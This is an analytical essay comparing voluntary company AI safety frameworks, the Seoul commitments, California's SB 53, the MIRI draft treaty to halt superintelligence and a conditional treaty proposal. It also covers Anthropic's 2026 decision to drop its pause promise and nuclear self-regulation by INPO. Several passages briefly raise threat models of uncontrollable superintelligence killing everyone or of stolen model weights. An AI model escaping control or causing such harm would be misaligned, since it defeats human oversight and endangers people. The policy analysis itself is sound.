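# Negotiated AI agreements and voluntary company safety frameworks: which can be enforced, and which last

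## Kinds of AI safety commitment and what makes one binding

AI safety commitments are promises about how someone will build, test, secure and release AI models to keep them from causing severe harm. Most come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer may write its promise alone, sign one jointly with rivals, or owe a duty under a contract or a law. States also make promises to each other. People often call any of these "binding" without distinguishing whether a legal duty exists, whether anyone can act on a breach, and how hard the promise is to weaken or leave.

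Which models count as "frontier" depends on the commitment and can change over time. Developers who signed a joint pledge in Seoul in May 2024 defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. California's 2025 statute SB 53 uses a fixed threshold instead. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The scope of the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 also changed. The first seven companies promised safeguards for models more powerful than any then released. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more joined two months later,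 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which brought in companies well behind the leaders.

### What a company framework contains

A company framework is a safety policy that a developer writes for itself and can change without anyone else's approval. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

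Most of these documents make conditional commitments. The developer describes a route to severe harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that route realistic, and tests whether its models reach it. If one does, the developer must apply safeguards it chose in advance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these "if-then commitments" in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

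OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model is rated "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model. Others limit what users can get from the model. Developers usually report their test results in a "system card" published with the model.

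All twelve company policies that METR counted covered safeguards on deployment and let the company revise its framework. Nine set conditions for halting deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, and the other four made no promise to stop it. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR counted.

The frameworks have still had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. However, there is no standardised external audit of compliance. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, slightly overstates the case in calling voluntary commitments the "actually operative" way of governing the most capable systems, because California and the European Union now have laws on the subject. But those laws rely on thresholds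 that the companies choose.

### The range of instruments

Unlike a company's own framework, some commitments involve outside parties. Several developers can sign the same pledge, or a regulator can attach a code of practice to a statute, as the EU has done. Under the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories adopt measures to comply with duties that the EU AI Act already imposes. A company that declines to sign still has those duties and must show compliance some other way.

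Contracts bind whoever signs them. For example, the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which concerns jobs rather than catastrophe, requires studios to tell writers when material the studios give them is AI-generated. Statutes bind even people who never agreed to them. Treaties bind states, and usually bind companies only through an implementing measure, meaning a statute, regulation, permit or contract that carries out the higher-level promise.

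| Kind | AI example | Date | Parties | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | April 2025 | OpenAI alone | Not by itself |
| Jointly signed pledge | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Sixteen developers at first, with the UK and South Korean governments | No |
| Code attached to a statute | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | More than two dozen companies by December 2025 | Not by itself; the duties come from the AI Act |
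| Contract | Writers Guild of America's Minimum Basic Agreement | Ratified October 2023 | The guild and the Hollywood studios | Yes |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | The state, which imposes duties on frontier developers | Yes |
| Treaty | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | States and the EU | Yes, for parties that ratify, once it is in force |

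The rows can overlap. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework. A statute can therefore oblige a company to follow a document that would not bind it otherwise, while the company still decides most of what the document contains.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen developers had agreed to them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later.

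Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and state what it will do when a model reaches one. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. This is the strongest term in the document. It is a pause commitment, meaning a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place.

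The commitment is weak because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Its approach "may evolve in the future" as long as it publishes any revision and the reasons for it, so it could move a threshold it found inconvenient and still comply.

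The easiest part of the commitment to check is whether each company published a policy. Ten of the original sixteen companies were on METR's list of twelve published policies in December 2025. Of the other six, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. This is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty attached, but it doesn't show whether the companies follow their policies.

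The pledge is a negotiated agreement because the two governments secured it from the companies. A negotiated agreement is a commitment whose terms at least one outside party, such as a government, union, regulator or rival, helped to settle. The pledge is still voluntary, because it creates no legal duty. A good deal of confusion about AI commitments comes from treating "voluntary" as the opposite of "negotiated", when a commitment can be both.

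### Binding, enforceable and durable

A commitment is *binding* when it creates a legal duty, even if no one can enforce it. It is *enforceable* when it is binding and someone has the right to complain of a breach to a body that has the power to decide the complaint and order a remedy. It is *durable* when it is hard to weaken or leave, because the rules on amendment and exit are strict or because the consequences of using them are too severe.

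The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a legally binding treaty, but no court can order a party to cut its emissions, and the United States has left it twice by giving notice. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a set of Cold War undertakings on security and human rights in Europe, is not legally binding. Its signatories specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, and *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses it as the best-known case of states refusing to create legal obligations. It has still lasted half a century, and no single signatory can rewrite it.

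An enforceable commitment includes a legal duty by definition, but it is not necessarily durable. The 2023 writers' contract let the guild go to arbitration if a studio broke the AI terms, but it expired on 1 May 2026, and both sides then had to bargain again.

An exit clause, which sets how and when a party may leave an agreement, can be misleading if read without considering what a party would lose by leaving. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Because each state judges this for itself, the clause is generous on paper, but no state has used it.

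### Obligation, precision and delegation

A yes-or-no answer on whether something is law hides a lot, and Abbott and colleagues, a group of five scholars that included Duncan Snidal, proposed a finer scale. Abbott and Snidal then used it to compare hard and soft law. It has three dimensions:

- *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of law.
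- *Precision* is the degree to which the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
- *Delegation* is the degree to which the parties have given third parties the authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation each run from low to high and can vary independently. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for instance, created precise legal duties but gave no one much authority to apply them.

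Low precision does less damage when delegation is high. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could mean almost anything, and the courts have spent more than a century working out what it does mean. Vague wording does more damage when no court stands behind it, because the people whose conduct the rule governs also interpret it.

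The 2023 White House commitments had this weakness. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had complied, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or only that it had published nothing, and the White House had set up no way to tell which.

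The Seoul commitments rank near the bottom of the scale. Obligation is low because the signatories call their promises voluntary. Precision is mixed. It is easy to check whether a company published a framework before the Paris summit, but thresholds can be based on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or "other relevant risk factors". There is almost no delegation. Governments may offer input and receive information, but nobody has the authority to rule that a company has broken its commitments.

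SB 53 is quite different. Obligation is high, and delegation is substantial because the state's attorney general can ask a court for civil penalties. The duty to publish a framework is precise, but developers choose their own thresholds. The law resembles the Sherman Act, except that the companies it is supposed to restrain are the first to define its vague terms.

The scale describes the form of a rule, not whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues left out compliance deliberately so that researchers could test whether legal form changes behaviour. The scale also only partly captures durability. It treats escape clauses as weakening obligation, but a precise, enforceable rule would still score well even if its author could repeal it next month.

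### Three views of what makes a commitment hold

One view is that only binding agreements negotiated with outside parties will hold when keeping them becomes expensive. Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, gives two reasons. A company can withdraw from a voluntary promise whenever it likes and face little immediate consequence. Competition also creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which all developers would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful.

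The same essay also contains much of the opposing case, for frameworks that companies write and revise themselves. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work, and a law passed too early may lock in the wrong ones. Companies can try practices first, and those that succeed can later become law or the standard of care that courts use to decide whether a developer was negligent. Wildeford ends up wanting voluntary frameworks first and laws later.

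According to a third view, legal form matters less than whether outsiders can see what a developer is doing and whether the developer loses more by breaking a promise than by keeping it. Abbott and colleagues lend this some support, noting that states comply with rules out of concern for reputation and reciprocity as well as law, and that the effect of legal status is hard to isolate.

The sharpest disagreement is over what it means when a developer rewrites a threshold. Defenders of company frameworks think the developer is learning, while advocates of binding agreements think it is escaping its commitment. People also disagree about how much time is available. Aviation took decades to move from voluntary standards to regulation, and Wildeford doubts that there will be as much time for AI. Those who put monitoring first disagree with both camps about what a court adds once inspection and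 commercial pressure are in place. They also have to work out how outsiders can inspect a company that has no legal duty to let them in.

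## The case for binding agreements negotiated with outside parties

The case for binding agreements starts from the prisoner's dilemma Wildeford described, in which a careful developer gives its rivals time to overtake it. Supporters conclude that restraint can last only if rivals have a legal duty to exercise it too.

Ayobami (2025) applies this argument to companies in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, warning that careful ones may give in to the pressure in order to survive. The paper's best evidence is a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached or neared a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also stopped promising to pause in cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

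In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to countries. "If only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence," they write. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

### A two-developer game

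In a simple game that illustrates the dilemma, developers A and B each choose to restrain or to race. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

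A unilateral pledge doesn't change any of these numbers. If A promises to restrain, B still does better by racing. A then gets 0, but would get 1 by breaking its promise.

A penalty that is certain to follow racing changes these payoffs. If the rival restrains, racing yields 4 minus the penalty, against 3 for restraint. If the rival races, racing yields 1 minus the penalty, against 0 for restraint. Without the penalty, racing gains 1 in both cases, so any penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 2, for example, racing alone yields 2 and racing together yields −1 for each side. Both sides therefore restrain, and neither is penalized. If the authorities catch only some offenders, the penalty has to be larger.

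The penalty also has to cover both developers. If it covers only A, then A restrains, B races, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the law. That law might be enforceable, but it gives A a good reason to lobby for repeal, so it probably won't last.

This assumes that racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. If the winner is likely to lose control of what it builds, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each side would then prefer to restrain itself as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and an agreement would need to reassure the two sides more than punish them. Scher and colleagues seem to believe this, since they call the incentive to cheat illusory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

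*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is less optimistic. In its model of a pause between the United States and China, both countries are better off if both pause, but each gains by advancing in secret. The supply of computing power also keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats late reaches the frontier where the pause froze development faster than one that cheats early.

### The MIRI draft agreement

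Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades.

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits how much computation a developer may use. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model and a hundredth of the level at which California treats a company as a frontier developer. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first open its code and data to review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.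 Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23, because many of them are public and nobody can recall them. The draft allows exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

These limits are useless if someone can train in secret, so much of the draft concerns chips. Each country must bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, into a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what operators do with the chips. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

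The draft also bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which may be its most contentious provision. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, within three years one chip could do the work of 16 today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to make the halt work without it.

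Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body would coordinate monitoring and adjust the limits, but either Council member could veto its decisions. In urgent cases the technical body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

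Any party can complain about another. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then order an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a breach, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. As a last resort, a party may also take protective actions on its own against any state, signatory or not, if it has credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence.

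This procedure would work much better against a small country than against the United States or China. The Council needs consensus to order an inspection, so either country can block an inspection of its own sites, and presumably a finding of breach as well. Each superpower would instead be restrained by the other's intelligence agencies and the threat of retaliation. The rival would impose the penalty in the game, and no neutral body would decide whether it was deserved.

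The exit clause uses the same "supreme interests" wording as the 1963 test ban, but it makes leaving very difficult. A state must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or put them under the Council's control, and after leaving it could still face protective actions. A country that has decided to race seems unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and endured sanctions. They mention tougher options, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

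### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023 and sets out its own. Developers could still carry out training runs above a size threshold, but they would have to let government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development paused.

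Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold for the institutes to set. In the proposals they reviewed, regulation starts at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that even supporters are far from agreeing on a text.

Several groups would share the checking. The institutes or other public bodies would test the models, and accredited private auditors could examine each developer's security and safety procedures. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. Governments would carry out inspections and look for undeclared projects in customs records, financial data and satellite images. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out the inspections instead, to reduce suspicion between states.

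This treaty should be easier to sign than the MIRI draft because it stops nothing until somebody finds a danger. But it therefore depends on tests, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Small changes in how testers word their questions can alter the results considerably. Scholefield and colleagues partly address this by letting the institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks stay below a set level, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Scher and colleagues think that waiting for a warning is a mistake, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one, which requires more invasive measures.

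Enforcement is the larger gap. Each state must impose the pause on its own companies, and the recommendations set no penalty for a state that fails to. The institutes may also be able to do their deepest testing only on models developed in their own country, so foreign governments would have to trust the results. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade terms and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining. If states that cheated could lose these, the loss might serve as a penalty.

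### Who complains, and against what standard

Negotiation also gives each party a reason to monitor the other. When a company breaks its own framework, there is often nobody outside the company with the right to object. Ayobami notes that an internal council reviews how Google DeepMind implements its framework. By contrast, a rival that has held back under an agreement has a strong reason to look for cheating and complain, because in the game its payoff falls from 3 to 0 if the other side cheats.

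A party with an interest in complaining can't do much without a right to complain. The governments behind the Seoul commitments have no such right. The MIRI draft includes one and also provides for asylum for whistleblowers. Rivals aren't impartial, though, and may complain just to slow a competitor down or keep quiet because they are cheating too.

Complaints are easier to judge when everyone has signed the same text. Ayobami reads Meta's framework as requiring safeguards only when a model has every ability needed for an attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has only some. One company could therefore halt a model that another would release, without either breaking its promise.

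American banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when each designed its own scenarios for testing its resilience. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, although banks could still use their own models to work out the effects. Ayobami wants AI regulators to do something similar by replacing phrases like "significant uplift" with lists of tasks. For example, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher would reach the third of four risk levels, and its developer could not release it without safeguards that lowered the risk to medium.

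This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker one for negotiation. The Federal Reserve didn't need the banks' consent, and Ayobami argues for national regulation, not a treaty. However, national rules may not reach foreign rivals, and a developer competing with one is again in the game in which only one side faces a penalty.

### States that stay outside

Even a treaty that bound both the United States and China could fail if another country kept developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without global enforcement, the next closest competitor would catch up in a couple of years.

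MIRI replies that a coalition could stop outsiders from getting AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the processors. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies dominate the supply of memory for the chips. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing clusters. Those that refused would face trade restrictions and possible sabotage of prohibited projects, and members would forbid their own citizens to help them. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its participation, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

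The reply is fairly convincing for the next few years. A country with few chips can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and the chips it has will wear out or become obsolete. The reply is less convincing over the decades the halt might last. MIRI admits that researchers outside the coalition could find methods that need less hardware, though it expects this to take a poorly equipped country many years. Its historical example isn't reassuring either, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. The world has so far survived that failure, but MIRI believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

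### The view from a state asked to join

Some treaty designs assume institutions that China doesn't have. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years and rely on national regulators that are independent of political decisions. Chinese regulators answer to the government and the ruling party, which may want the regulated companies to succeed.

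Much of the enforcement also falls to local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local officials might similarly protect an AI company that brought their province money and prestige. The company could also get around the rules itself, for example by training several models below the computing limit and then merging them.

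A treaty can allow for these problems. China already accepts visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works alongside nuclear regulators inside party-led ministries. Technical competence and outside verification seem to matter more there than the regulators' formal independence. The MIRI draft relies heavily on foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies, so it depends less on domestic regulators.

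A change in China's interests is harder to design around. China has trouble making the most advanced chips in large numbers, which gives it a reason to preserve its access to foreign suppliers. As it learns to make its own, it will lose less by leaving a treaty. The United States has even less reason to fear being cut off, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the country would give up its lead by signing.

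Smaller states have a different complaint. Under the MIRI draft they would accept inspections and research bans, but the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. The draft leaves the Council's eventual membership open to negotiation. MIRI also proposes that richer members help poorer ones with the costs, which would make joining cheaper but wouldn't give the poorer members a vote.

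### Political will

Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, emphasise that treaties are slow to negotiate and that the major powers compete fiercely. They would rather build on existing organisations and non-binding agreements, which might lead to firmer ones later.

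Supporters of a treaty reply that governments can start with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues outline a sequence starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs come next, and the two countries test ways of verifying limits before the full agreement takes effect. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to actual harm, so they want to require companies to report incidents.

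The early steps are mostly voluntary, which is awkward for people who believe that competition defeats voluntary restraint. The best answer is probably that these steps require little sacrifice. Telling a rival about a training run gives away much less than cancelling it, so there is less to gain by cheating. But going slowly is also risky. Chips keep spreading and training methods keep improving, and Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement that would work now might not work later.

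### The power of the enforcers

Tracking chips, approving training runs and monitoring researchers would give governments a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse it, but they think it would be worse if a company built a superintelligence it could control, because perhaps one to ten people would then hold unrivalled economic or military power with little public oversight. Scher and colleagues propose limiting government abuse through narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and transparency. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

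How convincing this is depends partly on how close superintelligence is. If it is many decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time and get little protection from them. The power to attack is more worrying, because a state could bomb a data centre on evidence it considered credible, and the Council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. Under the draft, parties must also not treat justified attacks as acts of aggression, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would comply after losing its data centres.

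## The case for frameworks that companies write and revise themselves

Company frameworks need no inspectors or treaty bodies, so they avoid most of the dangers of giving governments that much power. Their supporters also think that developers can currently write better safety rules than governments, and that a plan a company means to follow is worth more than a stricter promise it will abandon.

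### Who knows enough to write the rules

A developer is the first to learn what a new model can do, because it tests the model before anyone else can use it. The developer also finds out which safeguards work and what they cost. Legislators learn most of this later, largely from what developers choose to publish.

Even developers find it hard to write rules that last. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives several examples. Anthropic at first required comprehensive tests every three months, but found that staff were prioritizing frequent tests over better ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule that triggered stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently, because it decided that the level of ability it had in mind didn't justify those safeguards. In 2026 it revised its definition of automated AI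 research twice in four months.

If these rules had been in a statute, every developer would have had to follow them until legislators changed them. Wildeford wants company practice to come first and law later, and Anthropic (2026) says this sequence has already begun. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU have since started to require developers to publish them.

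This is a good argument against detailed early legislation, but a regulator can also revise technical rules without waiting for a new statute. And the company that knows most about a risk also pays for the safeguards, so it has a reason to revise the rules in its own favour.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of company frameworks, led the rewrite that ended this promise and published a long personal defence of the change.

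Both Anthropic and Karnofsky think the old policy did some good. It pushed the company to build better classifiers, in this case programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says this took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment made clear that the work mattered. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Nobody outside the company can check what it would have done without the policy.

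The main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one company may not reduce it. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky goes further and argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and hire staff. If he is right, one company's pause will not persuade them to stop.

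A pause might still alert governments to the danger, but the company would have to explain why it had paused, and the evidence may be too weak to justify it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would look alarmist. He accepts that a unilateral pause could become a good idea, but he doesn't want to promise one in advance.

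The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. The company made that judgment itself, and such a finding could have forced it to stop work for a long time. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He expects staff to be more honest about risk now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer requires a pause. This is perhaps his most persuasive reason, but it equally supports keeping the pause and letting an outside assessor decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

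The remaining reason was that no single company could meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from the world's most capable hackers. RAND says the highest level of security it describes is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights that well by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely.

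Anthropic had never fully defined its higher safeguards, so it could have kept the promise by setting them low enough to meet. It says this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It could also have waited to drop the promise until keeping it became too burdensome. Karnofsky thinks that would have taught other developers that they can scrap a commitment as soon as it is inconvenient. He also thinks regulators should know that companies do not plan to pause alone, and he agrees that society can't leave the matter to companies.

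Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as a firm commitment, and that some people had relied on it when deciding where to work. They also pointed out that the company's leaders have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's candour is better than a false promise, and a government that believed the promise might have seen less need for a law. But the episode also weakens the case for voluntary pause commitments, because Anthropic dropped this one when it began to think it might have to pause.

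### Plans, recommendations and promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use it, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe much more easily. For itself, Anthropic mostly promises effort rather than that result. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds.

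A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger from its models and explains why their benefits justify that danger. If a major reason for going ahead with a model is Anthropic's argument that it adds little to the risk other developers already create, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must then approve the report.

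Karnofsky admits that nothing in the policy requires these documents to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare them with other companies' reports and that employees who care about safety will keep the standard high. He also thinks people work harder towards a goal they can reach, just as a runner does better chasing a personal best than a world record.

The policy still contains some promises to delay development. They appear in an appendix, and whether they apply depends on what competitors are doing. The strongest promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

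| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
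| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, though it is not in the appendix. It describes the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

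Promises of this kind could work in principle. In the two-developer game, if one developer credibly promises to match its rival's restraint, the rival gets 3 by restraining and 1 otherwise, so it restrains. But each developer must be able to see what the other is doing, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. There may also be more than two developers, and the promise to match competitors' safety no longer applies if even one of them is careless. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions and expects both its benefits and its drawbacks to be small.

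### National competitiveness

Anthropic's argument about rival companies also applies to rival countries. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States leads in AI, that this lead matters for its security, and that a binding treaty would give other countries time to catch up. They expect authoritarian states to cheat or stay out, noting that China declined to endorse even a nonbinding document on military AI.

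McBride and Thierer also doubt that inspectors could verify compliance. Nuclear treaties had a clear aim, but there is no agreement about what "safe" AI means. Nuclear weapons also need components that are scarce, expensive or difficult to move, while McBride and Thierer expect the cost of training advanced models to fall. To check whether a model complied, inspectors might need access to code and data that companies and governments consider too valuable to share. A treaty that limited what models may output could also conflict with American protections for free speech.

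The objection about access to code is stronger than the one about hardware, because a few companies still control the supply of advanced chips. This is why the MIRI draft concentrates on tracking chips. McBride and Thierer's argument about cheating also seems inconsistent. They say that states break their legal commitments when their security is threatened, but they accept that monitoring works for nuclear weapons, even though few things matter more to a state's security.

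Even if they are right about treaties, this doesn't show that company frameworks keep anyone safe. A company can relax its framework if a foreign rival gets close. That is part of the appeal for someone worried about national competitiveness, but someone worried about catastrophe would dislike the framework for that reason.

### Nuclear power's self-regulator

The best evidence that an industry can police itself comes from American nuclear power. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission had advised the industry to set and police its own standards, because following regulations was not enough. One of INPO's founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the industry had been equating compliance with safety.

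INPO sends teams to inspect each plant. *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that INPO at the time evaluated each plant about every 17 months, against standards higher than the legal minimum. INPO had no legal authority and relied on pressure from other companies. Each plant gets a numerical grade, and chief executives hear the criticism in person. The NRC's current chair told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

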